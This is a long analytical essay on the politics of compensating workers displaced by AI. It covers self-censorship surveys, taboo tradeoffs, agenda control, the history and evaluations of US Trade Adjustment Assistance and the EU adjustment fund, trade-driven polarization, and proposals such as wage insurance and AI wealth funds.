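Self-censorship is common in the United States. Gibson and Sutherland, in *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, report that the share of Americans who don't feel free to speak their minds has tripled since the height of McCarthyism, the anti-communist campaign of the early 1950s, and exceeded four in ten in 2020. They connect the rise with affective polarization. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Keeping Your Mouth Shut* points out that "free to speak your mind" is vague, and some respondents may mean that strangers are rude to them online.

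Better-educated Americans are more likely to censor themselves. According to WashU's *Free speech?*, 27 per cent of people without a high school diploma do so, compared with 34 per cent of high school graduates and 45 per cent of those with at least some college education. Better-educated people may have more to lose at work, which could outweigh their greater confidence. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely office jobs, so many of the people with the most direct experience of the AI transition are also among the most likely to censor themselves.

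*Was ist Freiheit?* (Petersen 2025) reports the Allensbach Institute's long-running surveys on whether Germans feel able to state political opinions freely or think it better to be careful. The share who felt free was 63 per cent in 2017, 45 per cent in 2021 and 46 per cent in October 2025. Many Germans would also restrict what others say, and just under half said the law should forbid anyone to call homosexuality an illness.

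Traunmüller (2026), in *Meinungsfreiheit in Deutschland*, used a randomly recruited panel of several thousand people. He randomly split them into groups and asked each group about a different topic, so differences between topics can't come from differences between the people asked.

| Subject | Survey | Feel unfree to speak in public | Held back at least once in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration policy | January 2026 | 36% | 30% |
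| Israel and Palestine | January 2026 | 33% | 23% |
| Cultural and religious diversity | January 2026 | 31% | 37% |
| Gender equality policy | January 2026 | 27% | 23% |
| Climate policy | July 2025 | 26% | 22% |
| Economic policy | July 2025 | 25% | 19% |

(The 37 per cent for diversity is odd, since Traunmüller calls migration the most sensitive subject on every measure. One of the two is probably a slip.)

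About a quarter of Germans feel unfree to talk about economic policy, and the share is 11 points higher for migration. Some people would therefore stay out of a debate about a plan for displaced workers even if it never mentioned foreigners, and more would if it did. These shares can change quickly. In March 2024, 47 per cent felt unfree to talk about migration.

The gap between voters of different parties is far larger than the gap between topics. Traunmüller found that 73 per cent of people who voted for the AfD, Germany's radical-right party, felt unfree to say in public what they thought about politics, against 9 per cent of Green voters. People who felt unfree were also more likely to have suffered for their opinions, which suggests that the feeling is more than grievance. He estimates that 1.9 to 2.9 million people a year lose friends over their opinions and 0.6 to 1.5 million have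 trouble at work. These figures rest on respondents' own accounts, and a friendship may end for several reasons.

The AfD, which demands less immigration, took 20.8 per cent of the vote in February 2025, and Allensbach had it at 25 per cent that October. Germans who want less immigration can vote for the party in private, so the taboo that operates at work and among friends has not kept the option out of politics. It may instead affect who argues for restriction. If cautious people who want moderate restrictions stay out of the discussion, only people who don't mind their neighbours' disapproval will make the case.

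### Refusing to weigh

Other options fail because listeners find it offensive to compare them at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a community treats it as too important to trade against ordinary things. Weighing something sacred against money or convenience is a taboo tradeoff.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 127 students from campus political groups what people should be allowed to buy and sell. The list had five ordinary items, such as food, a house or a lawyer's services, and nine others, including votes, body organs, adoption rights for orphans, a substitute to serve one's prison sentence, and the right to become an American citizen. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others.

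Libertarians were barely annoyed by any of the trades, while socialists objected even to some of the ordinary purchases, so the line between sacred and ordinary depends on the group. That line also changes over time. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to offer permanent residence in return for a gift of $1 million.

Thinking about a taboo tradeoff seems to make people want to prove their loyalty. Liberals and conservatives in the study were more willing to volunteer against a fictitious ballot measure to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they were asked just after reading the list of forbidden purchases (about 5.6 out of 7) than if they were asked before reading it (4.4).

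In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who had to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the other, a second dying boy needed the same liver, so Robert faced a tragic tradeoff between two sacred values. Robert either decided quickly or agonised for a long time. The table gives readers' average outrage at his decision, again from 1 to 7.

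| What Robert chose | Decided quickly | Thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over $1 million | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| $1 million over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Readers thought better of Robert for taking his time when the alternative was another child, but worse of him when it was money, even if he then did what they wanted. He saved Johnny in both cells of the top row, yet readers were more than twice as outraged when he thought about it for a long time, so they seem to have objected to the hesitation itself.

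This complicates the hope that careful discussion will settle who bears the losses from AI. A committee that spends a year weighing workers' livelihoods against cheaper phone bills may anger people more than one that takes a side in an afternoon. Whether people see long deliberation as wise or shabby depends on how they see the tradeoff.

Politicians can influence whether people see a trade-off as taboo. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with violations of sacred values when someone redescribes them as routine or tragic. The hospital's $1 million, for instance, might pay for equipment that saves other patients, so lives are at stake either way. In the region, a councillor could say that taxing the owners' savings would pay for care homes, so delaying the software would leave old people without help.

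That description may be accurate, but a dishonest councillor can use it just as easily. An owner who means to keep the whole 60 million a year can also talk about painful necessities. Redescribing a choice makes it easier to discuss but doesn't show that the tradeoff is real, so somebody still has to check whether the money would reach the care homes.

Taboos also apply to facts. In other experiments in the 2000 paper, people committed to racial equality were the least willing to use statistics that correlated with race, and the angriest at anyone who did. A debate about which workers compete with recent immigrants needs figures broken down by origin, and some participants will find the request for them insulting. They may be right to suspect the motives of whoever is asking, but the figures might also weaken the case for restricting immigration.

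### Is AI at work a moral absolute?

The evidence suggests that moral opposition to automation is narrower than a widespread belief that machines must never replace workers. If most people held that belief, any plan that accepted automation would be a taboo tradeoff, and talk of compensation would sound like a bribe.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about automating 940 occupations. Each person judged a sample of jobs twice, first with AI as it is now and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The share of occupations that people supported automating rose from 30 per cent in the first case to 58 per cent in the second. For 12 per cent, or about 110 occupations, people found automation morally repugnant however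 good the AI was.

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (Market Designer, 2026) lists some of the scores on a scale from 1 to 7, including 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 2.17 for file clerks. Switchboard operators, a category that includes answering services, scored 2.52. They are the closest match on the list to the region's call-centre workers, and their low score puts them far from the jobs treated as sacred. But respondents were judging whether a machine should do the job, and a person can be happy for software to answer the phone while thinking it disgraceful to abandon the worker it replaced.

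Moral objections to using AI in certain jobs also protect some workers better than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people want to shield from AI tend to pay more and to employ more white people and more women. If public feeling decided which jobs to protect, many of the workers who can least afford to lose their jobs would therefore get the least protection.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues, examines opposition to AI on principle. It found that few Americans opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. Their views on different uses of AI were consistent, as if they came from one general feeling. In a later grading task, people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 per cent less, even though it would have benefited them.

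Survey respondents give up nothing by saying that no evidence would change their minds, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that people who call a value infinite often make choices that contradict it. The grading task is better evidence because participants gave something up. However, it shows only a correlation, and people who distrust AI's accuracy may both moralize it and avoid it. *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) discusses whether it is reasonable to treat AI as a moral absolute, and its introduction stresses that those who do are a minority, however loud.

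Workers seem fairly pragmatic about automation. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that they favoured automating 46.1 per cent of their current tasks, after the researchers prompted them to consider job loss and reduced enjoyment. But someone who wants a machine to do their expense reports may not want it to take over their job.

People can also hide their use of AI without thinking it wrong. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations and told them that an evaluator's feedback would affect whether they got more work. They followed the recommendations less when the evaluator could see this, and their performance suffered. They may have feared looking lazy or replaceable. A manager or government that openly asks workers how much of their work AI already does will probably get too low an answer.

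### Keeping an issue off the agenda

An option can drop out of debate without anyone feeling shame or outrage. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only votes and open disputes miss much of how power works, because a powerful group can also use rules, procedures and prevailing values to keep disputes from arising. Only questions harmless to the group then come up for a decision.

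A grievance has to get through several stages before anyone votes on it. Suppose a few call-centre workers want compensation. Somebody has to turn their complaint into a demand, get an official to take it seriously, find a committee with authority over it and get it onto that committee's agenda. The regional planning committee may spend three meetings on the owners' new data centre, while its chair rules that taxing them is a matter for the national government. The finance officer may drop the idea of a tax after guessing that the owners would leave, even if they have said nothing.

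This theory is hard to test, because almost any inaction benefits somebody, and plenty of issues go undebated because nobody cares about them. In a 1971 book on air pollution, the political scientist Matthew Crenson addressed this problem by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar pollution. East Chicago passed rules on dirty air in 1949, but Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The company hardly campaigned against the rules. Crenson argued that its importance to the city was enough to make people hesitate. Two cities are a small sample, but East Chicago at least provides a baseline for judging Gary's inaction.

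### Why parliaments rarely propose compensation

Compensation makes up only 2.3 per cent of the responses to AI that members of parliament propose. Taboo, lack of interest, prematurity or agenda control could each explain this low share, and each would produce different evidence.

If compensation is taboo, more politicians should favour it in private than in public, and those who mention it should be penalised. A list experiment could test the first prediction. Researchers give half of a group of legislators three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus "workers who lose their jobs to AI should receive a permanent income". If the first half agree with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 40 per cent support the income, though no legislator has had to say so individually. If only 15 per cent support it when asked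 openly, the gap would suggest a taboo.

There are few signs of a taboo so far. Senator Sanders has not been shunned for wanting to tax AI companies' stock, nor has Third Way for proposing wage insurance. It is probably harder to admit the premise of such proposals, that some voters will end up worse off.

Lack of interest is a weaker explanation. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 40 per cent of white-collar workers in its American and British surveys thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, as did 29 per cent of manual and service workers. Members of parliament also talk readily about job loss, and financial help was the most popular response in Di Tella and Rodrik's garment-plant experiment. Voters may like help in general but object to paying for it, which a survey could test by including a tax rise in the question.

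It is more plausible that compensation is premature, since nobody can yet identify the people a payment should reach. If so, compensation should come up first in the countries and industries where losses appear first, and its share of the debate should grow with the losses. The speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied end in April 2026, which may be too early to show this pattern.

However, politicians have proposed retraining even though nobody knows which skills AI will leave valuable. That uncertainty should discourage every response, so something else must be holding back compensation in particular, most likely the question of who would pay for it.

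Bachrach and Baratz's argument about agenda control is relevant here because the people who would pay for compensation are unusually rich and have spent heavily on elections. A version of Crenson's comparison would look at places with similar job losses that depend to different degrees on AI companies for tax revenue or campaign money. If legislators propose compensation in the less dependent places but not in the more dependent ones, agenda control is the better explanation. If proposals remain rare in both after several years of visible losses, politicians probably think voters don't want to pay.

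So far, most of the silence seems to be explained by the early stage of the AI transition and the unwelcome cost of responding to it. Taboo better explains the lack of debate about who should be admitted to the country while call centres close.

### The case for silence

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended some kinds of silence in a 1988 essay on what he called gag rules. He argued that a group can sometimes cooperate only if it agrees to leave its most divisive question alone. Citizens who would fight over which religion is true can share a state, and debate everything else, once they stop asking the government to decide that question.

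Holmes did not think gag rules were neutral. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. The rule kept the quarrel out of the chamber for a while, but it harmed enslaved people, who had no part in the agreement. It also gave opponents of slavery a second cause, the right to petition, and they sent more petitions than before. A gag rule seems easier to defend when the people it harms have agreed to it.

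The region could settle who pays the call-centre workers and leave immigration to a later year. This might get wage insurance through a divided council, but the council would soon have to decide whether recent arrivals who lost call-centre jobs qualify, which would reopen the immigration debate. Negotiators sometimes handle such questions by meeting in confidence and publishing only the result.

Another question is whom a taboo shields. Bursztyn and colleagues ran their main experiment in 2018 with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They offered each person an extra dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants far less immigration. They also quoted its founder's opinion that European-American culture needs a European-American majority. Half the participants learned that their decisions would stay anonymous, while the others had reason to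 think people in their area would see them.

Before making the offer, the researchers truthfully told some participants that Donald Trump had won Pittsburgh's metropolitan area in 2016, and the rest that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county.

| What participants read | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

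Being visible put off about a third of would-be donors among people who read about Clinton, but none among those who read about Trump. Private donations were the same in both groups, so the news seems to have changed what people thought of their neighbours rather than what they thought of immigrants. Those who read about Trump guessed that 50 per cent of local voters agreed with two strongly anti-immigrant statements, compared with 43 per cent for those who read about Clinton.

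The penalties for speaking also weakened. In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats split two dollars between themselves and a stranger who had made the donation. They gave more to strangers who had donated publicly in a place Trump had won. The researchers' explanation is that someone who donates publicly in a pro-Trump neighbourhood may just be trying to fit in, so the donation reveals less about the person.

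Chicago magazine's *How President Trump Is Eroding Norms* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on an early version of the research. He found it suggestive but said it did not demonstrate an erosion of norms against incivility, still less against violence. Bursztyn and colleagues think that open hostility could lead to more hate crimes and make it easier to organise, but they did not measure either effect. A dollar is also a very small stake, and some participants may simply have wanted the money.

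### Whom speaking up exposes

Taboos do harm even when they protect somebody. If the councillor who wants fewer foreign workers says so, his colleagues can ask how much that would help. It would offset at most a sixteenth of each displaced worker's loss. While the proposal stays unspoken, its supporters can believe that it would solve everything and that the council is hiding the solution. An open debate might well reduce its support.

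The harm from that debate falls mainly on other people. The councillor risks his reputation, but the 1,000 newcomers may hear their neighbours discuss whether they should be there, and many of them can't vote. Call-centre workers would feel insulted by the other councillor's view that the region owes displaced workers nothing, but they have votes and perhaps a union to answer with. The case for a taboo is stronger when the people it protects can't answer back.

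What the norm forbids also matters. The donation experiment tested support for an organisation whose founder wanted to preserve an ethnic majority, which is very different from proposing a two-year limit on visas. Its results therefore don't show whether a civil argument about immigration numbers would harm anyone. Traunmüller did not ask Germans who feel unable to discuss migration policy what they would have said, so they may have either kind of opinion in mind. A council could try to permit arguments about numbers and penalise contempt for people, but speeches will sometimes contain both. Ireland referred the question of abortion, which politicians had long avoided, to an assembly of citizens chosen by lot, with a chair and agreed rules.

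Anonymous polling may be a gentler way to break a silence, but it would encourage an option's hateful supporters along with its thoughtful ones. If the council published how many residents privately favour each option, cautious people with unpopular but respectable views would learn that others shared them, and the meeting with 100 thresholds would no longer depend on one speaker. The sentence about Trump winning Pittsburgh worked in much the same way. People who had been hiding a view learned from it how common that view was likely to be, and they stopped hiding it. The council couldn't control which supporters its figures encouraged to speak.

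## What trade policy shows about promises to compensate losers

Governments have already tried to compensate the losers from freer trade, which lowers prices for nearly everyone but closes some factories. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs, pay the people who lost income, and leave nobody worse off. This is possible whenever the winners gain more than the losers lose. In the call-centre region, owners and customers gain 60 million a year and workers lose 30 million, so there is enough money to compensate the workers.

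Economists often ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers. Hyman (2018) points out in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that this test lets them stay agnostic about whether redistribution works in practice. But a worker who is about to lose 15,000 a year needs to know whether the money will arrive.

### What a promise is worth

Suppose the region promises its call-centre workers the full 30 million a year, and the workers think there is a 40 per cent chance that the payments will continue. The promise is then worth 12 million a year to them. They still expect to lose 18 million a year, so it is rational for them to oppose the software, even though the region as a whole would gain from it.

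A bigger promise doesn't solve this. At a 40 per cent chance of payment, the promise would have to be 75 million a year to be worth 30 million to the workers, but the owners and customers gain only 60 million. If they promised all of it, the workers would value the promise at 24 million. The owners and customers can't afford a promise that would win the workers over until the workers think the chance of payment is at least 50 per cent.

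The workers' doubts are reasonable. Before the software arrives, they can strike, lobby the council and vote as a block, but afterwards they are scattered across shops and care homes, and the owners have what they wanted. Even a government that intends to keep its promise can lose the next election. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a new majority ends the scheme for good, workers promised ten years of payments will receive slightly under six years' worth on average.

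Paying in advance is the surest remedy. If the owners hand over ten years of compensation, 300 million, before they switch on the software, the workers don't have to trust anyone, but most owners would have to borrow to do it. Paying half in advance would raise the value of the promise from 120 million to 210 million, because the workers would have 150 million in hand and a 40 per cent chance of getting the rest.

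A legal entitlement also helps, since workers can sue for money the law guarantees, though a legislature can change the law. A dedicated fund makes the payments harder to cut, because they no longer compete with schools and roads in each year's budget. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and since 2016 politicians have repeatedly paid less than the amount set by the formula in state law.

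### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The longest test of the bargain is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that paid and retrained workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Leibenluft (2026), a former White House budget official, traces its history in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. He wants policymakers to learn from it before AI displaces many people.

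In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, asked a presidential commission on trade to support aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The commission rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy took it up as a senator, and as president he used it to win labour support for lower tariffs. Under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, these workers could receive up to 75 per cent of their old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks while in training.

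Workers had to show that imports were the major cause of their job loss, and that a trade agreement had caused the rise in imports. In the first six years, applicants filed 26 petitions and officials approved none. By the 1970s unions were calling the programme "burial insurance".

Congress loosened the test in 1974 and required a decision within 60 days. Officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, more than half of them in 1980. After Ronald Reagan became president, Congress cut the payments and his administration judged claims more harshly. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years. The 1974 law had also created a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but no administration put it into operation.

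In the programme's later form, three or more workers, their employer, a union or a state career centre could file a petition. A Department of Labor investigator then decided whether imports had cut the firm's sales, whether it had moved production abroad, or whether it supplied or bought from a firm in either position. Approval covered everyone who lost a job at that plant within a three-year window. According to Hyman, the benefits averaged about $10,000 a year for two years of training, plus $15,000 a year in extended unemployment pay.

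Petitions filed between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, and officials approved 63 per cent of them. Hyman cites an estimate that 25 to 45 per cent of workers offered the benefits took them up. Together these figures suggest that only 16 to 28 per cent of the workers covered by petitions received help. Some of the others had weak claims or quickly found new jobs, but many more workers never had a petition filed for them. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The call-centre workers' 40 per cent looks generous by comparison.

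Service workers first qualified for US Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2009, but in July 2021 the programme reverted to older rules that excluded them (Roll Call, 2021). Under the expanded rules, a call-centre worker could have received help if the job had moved to Manila, but the programme has never covered workers replaced by software.

### Earnings after retraining

For decades most evaluations were discouraging. The research firm Mathematica concluded in 2012 that the programme cost society $53,802 more per participant than it returned. But it compared participants with other unemployed people, who may have differed from them in unmeasured ways. Many participants also finished training during the Great Recession, when jobs were scarce.

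Hyman made a better comparison by using differences between investigators. Some approved far more petitions than others, and they received cases almost at random, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could have quite different chances of approval. Hyman compared such groups among about 300,000 workers to separate the programme's effect from differences between people who enrol and people who do not.

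Workers who took up the benefits gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In hard-hit areas they were also more likely to move or change industry.

The yearly gains shrank to nothing by the tenth year. Hyman found this decline only in states where training was short, and he suggests that the skills became obsolete. That is a bad sign for retraining workers displaced by AI, because software may make new office skills obsolete faster than it did in the 1990s and 2000s. The gain also falls well short of full compensation, since $50,000 over ten years is $5,000 a year and the call-centre workers lose $15,000 a year.

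Hyman estimates that the programme returns between 0 and 9.1 per cent a year on its costs, and regards this as a lower bound. The estimate applies mostly to workers from stand-alone manufacturing plants, so it may not hold for bank clerks.

Wage insurance has done well on a smaller scale. The programme offered older workers up to $10,000 towards the gap between their old pay and their new pay. Leibenluft describes research by Hyman and two other economists that compared workers just above and just below the qualifying age of 50. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 per cent for two years and added $18,000 to earnings over four years. The programme also returned more to the government than it cost. The results are good evidence for Third Way's plan to insure older workers' wages against AI, though they don't show how younger workers would respond.

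### Votes and tariffs

Kennedy's bargain was meant to win political support as well as help workers. Margalit (2011) tested whether it won support by comparing changes in the president's vote with local job losses. According to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a press release on his research, George W. Bush lost about 180,000 votes in 2004 because of jobs lost to foreign competition, or one vote for every 7.1 jobs. Voters reacted less to jobs lost for other reasons. Bush lost less support in areas where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for help.

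The last result suggests that compensation softens the backlash, but refusals might also have made voters angrier. Margalit checked whether officials had turned down more petitions in Democratic areas and found that this did not explain the pattern.

Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, studied demands for protection instead of votes. After adjusting for the size of the trade shock, they found that counties with a history of successful petitions for adjustment assistance had fewer requests for measures such as anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. The result held within the steel industry, which uses these duties heavily. Rejected petitions had no similar effect, so the help itself seems to have mattered, rather than the chance to apply.

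Kim and Pelc also found that successful petitions won votes for Democratic candidates. That may be one reason Republicans haven't been eager to keep the programme going.

### Why the programme lapsed

The programme expired at the end of June 2022, and the Department of Labor had to stop deciding petitions at once. Workers already in the programme could still receive benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), a government fact sheet, reports that 3,110 people were still receiving them in September 2023. The legal entitlement therefore protected only people whom officials had approved before the programme expired.

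By March 2026 nearly 200,000 workers were waiting on petitions that nobody had the authority to decide, according to *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026), a press release from Representative Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat. Her bill would restore the programme for seven years. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supports the bill, though it briefly opposed the programme in the 1970s. The release cites the $50,000 gain in earnings but omits that the yearly gains faded away. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and shows the bill still in committee. The Trump administration has proposed closing the programme permanently.

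The current Congress ends in January 2027. Unless it passes the bill before then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The programme's major renewals usually came when a president wanted something from Congress on trade. Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs, and in 1974, 2002 and 2015 presidents wanted authority to negotiate trade deals. Once both parties had cooled on new deals, nobody needed to win the losers' consent. Leibenluft sensibly concludes that future help for workers should not be a bargaining chip for some other policy, but the programme passed because it was one.

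Workers facing AI have less bargaining power than workers facing trade agreements. Congress must approve a trade agreement, so unions and their allies can withhold votes, but a company can replace its call centre with software without legislative approval. Local permits for data centres are a partial exception, because a council could require the developer to pay into a fund for displaced workers before construction starts. However, the workers who lose their jobs may live in another state.

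### The European fund

The European Union's version, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, dates from 2007. When a large employer lays off workers, the national government can apply for money to cover part of the cost of retraining, job-search help and allowances for people in training. The country still pays for ordinary unemployment benefits itself.

The two programmes treat the cause of a layoff differently. The European fund at first covered layoffs caused by trade, but since 2021 it has covered major restructuring whatever the reason, including automation. The main threshold is 200 redundancies, down from 1,000 originally. If the region were in the EU and its call centres dismissed all 2,000 workers in a few months, its government could apply without having to show whether the jobs had gone to software or to Manila.

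The fund is small, however, and its budget is as vulnerable to political decisions as the American programme's was. In 2024 EU governments cut its ceiling from €186 million a year to €30 million, in 2018 prices. At €5,000 per worker, that would help 6,000 people a year across the EU.

Europeans who lose their jobs rely far more on their national welfare states. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, cites the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that most European countries already had generous social insurance when they opened to trade, while the United States redistributed little of the gain and may have provoked a protectionist backlash. On this account, a permanent system that covers everybody is more credible than a special promise to one group, because ending it would hurt many voters.

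Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026), in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, want the EU to direct some of its existing social and regional funds according to how exposed each place is to AI. They also warn that, where unions cover many workers, European firms may respond to AI by hiring fewer people instead of dismissing staff. A fund that relies on redundancy counts would miss this drop in hiring.

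### Import competition and polarization

When compensation reaches few of the losers, their votes may change. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American election results from 2000 to 2016 across areas that faced different levels of competition from Chinese imports. They call their evidence of a political realignment "strong though not definitive".

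Autor and colleagues found that counties more exposed to import competition moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. In congressional elections, exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both.

In a companion note on the 2016 election, the same four economists estimated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have chosen Hillary Clinton if China's share of the market had grown half as much. Because Trump won those states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, many other modest influences could also have changed the result.

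Other economists dispute that imports push voters to the right. In *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, Che, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared voting after 2000 with voting in the 1990s and found that counties more exposed to trade with China moved towards the Democrats. This gain disappeared after 2010, when the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, rose within the Republican Party. They relate the shift to the parties' positions on trade. House Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote for protection in the 2000s, but the two parties voted alike on trade in the 1990s and 2010s.

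*Winners and Losers in International Trade* offers another reading. In its national estimates, the sitting president's party tends to lose votes when imports rise and gain them when exports rise. Anger at incumbents would explain both the votes Bush lost in 2004 and the swing against the Democrats in 2016.

The tariffs of Trump's first term help separate these explanations because he was the incumbent in 2020. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had not raised employment or earnings in the protected areas by 2023. Yet a 2024 version of the paper reported that people in these areas had become more likely to vote for Trump's re-election. This supports Che and colleagues' view that voters respond to which party offers protection. It also suggests that a government can win votes with a tariff that creates no jobs, perhaps because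 people see that it took their side. Adjustment assistance raised earnings, but it reached too few people to win comparable support.

If the same holds for AI, job losses will probably help whichever party, left or right, offers something to the people who lose out, whether or not what it offers works.

### Judging AI and offshoring by the same standard

Voters may react differently to AI than they did to trade. Magistro and colleagues compared the two in a conjoint experiment, in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians judged invented scenarios. The researchers varied the details at random to measure how much each one affected people's judgments. These details included whether a company adopted generative AI or moved work abroad, and what happened to jobs and prices as a result.

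Respondents cared about price changes at least as much as job changes in every scenario. This result is more favourable to automation than the usual talk of backlash suggests. However, a hypothetical price cut is easy to see, while real savings can be tiny. In the call-centre region, each customer saves 20 a year and may never notice, but everyone hears about the 2,000 lost jobs.

Respondents also preferred AI to offshoring, as people did in the layoff experiments that varied the reason for a plant's closure. This preference was stronger among Democrats. By 2026 Democrats had become more hostile to AI than Republicans in most polls, but a person can dislike AI and still prefer it to sending the work abroad.

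Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that supporters of every party ranked retraining as their first choice of remedy, regulation second and a wider safety net third. People who expected AI to replace workers tended to be conservative and were more likely to want robot taxes and limits on immigration, while optimists leaned liberal. Magistro told the university that these attitudes could still be changed.

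Her team's earlier experiment in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States tested the premise of the bargain more directly. About 7,500 people read about a company automating its work. Some read only about the costs, while others also read about gains in jobs or lower prices. The decision's average fairness rating was 3.23 among people who read only about the costs, 3.68 among those who read about the benefits in general terms, and 3.37 among those who saw specific figures for the winners and losers.

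Neither kind of information changed support for any of eight policies, which included social spending, a basic income, retraining and a tax on automation. No average moved by more than 0.07 on a five-point scale. Learning that the winners can afford to compensate the losers may thus make people more comfortable with automation but no more willing to make the winners pay.

### Proposals for workers who lose out to AI

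Leibenluft notes that members of Congress, academics and AI companies have presented Trade Adjustment Assistance as a model. Anthropic's list of policy ideas from October 2025 includes a version of the programme for people displaced by AI. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, had already proposed extending the programme to automation, using a list of affected occupations kept by the Department of Labor.

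Others want to tax the winners directly. Garekar reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren favours higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. Senator Sanders's proposed levy on AI companies' stock would go into an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund. President Trump planned to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their leaders, an idea that Garekar says would once have been considered fringe. Unions affiliated with the AFL-CIO would rather prevent the losses by getting guarantees that companies won't cut jobs or pay when they adopt AI.

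Any plan that pays only people harmed by AI has to identify them, and identifying victims was already the old programme's main weakness. Officials could at least look for rising imports or a factory in Mexico. A company that adopts AI may reorganise several departments at once, and even its managers may not know how many jobs the software eliminated. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed making large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Such reports would help researchers, but they would depend on employers' own explanations for the layoffs.

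Employers may also have reasons to give the wrong explanation for layoffs. Companies filed 36 per cent of trade petitions, and the government paid the benefits, so a company had little to lose by blaming imports. Hyman warns that some may have laid off extra people once they knew the workers qualified. If companies had to pay a tax when they blamed AI, they would have a strong reason to blame something else.

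A list of high-risk occupations removes the need to judge each layoff individually. Leibenluft suggests that workers in these occupations could qualify for help automatically when they lose their jobs. He would make most help available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, because otherwise a well-paid employee displaced by AI could get far more than a low-wage worker dismissed for another reason. In 1973, President Nixon similarly proposed replacing trade assistance with better unemployment benefits for everyone.

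Helping more of the people who lose their jobs either costs more in total or leaves less for each person. Suppose the region can spend 30 million a year, and 10,000 of its people have lost their jobs for various reasons, including the 2,000 from the call centres.

| Who receives the money | People | Yearly payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lost their jobs to AI | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Everyone who lost a job | 10,000 | 3,000 |
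| All residents | 1,000,000 | 30 |

The payments in the first row compensate people in full, but only if the region can identify the right 2,000 people. If it did no better than Trade Adjustment Assistance, about 300 to 600 of them would receive the money. The payments in the second row reach all 2,000 but leave each of them 12,000 a year short. Paying all 10,000 people 15,000 each would cost 150 million a year, two and a half times what AI saves the region.

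The third row resembles a public wealth fund that pays everyone a dividend. Sanders's plan is strong on credibility because the public would own the shares from the start, so a later government would have to dismantle the fund instead of quietly letting a programme expire. Politicians could still reduce the payments, as they have in Alaska. A fund with a very large stake could pay much more than 30 each, but an equal dividend gives displaced workers no more than people whose jobs were never at risk.

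Wage insurance falls between these designs. It needs only an old payslip and a new one, so the government does not have to determine why the first job ended. It pays nothing to people who can't find another job. Third Way's version covers only older workers displaced by AI, so the government would again have to determine why they lost their jobs.

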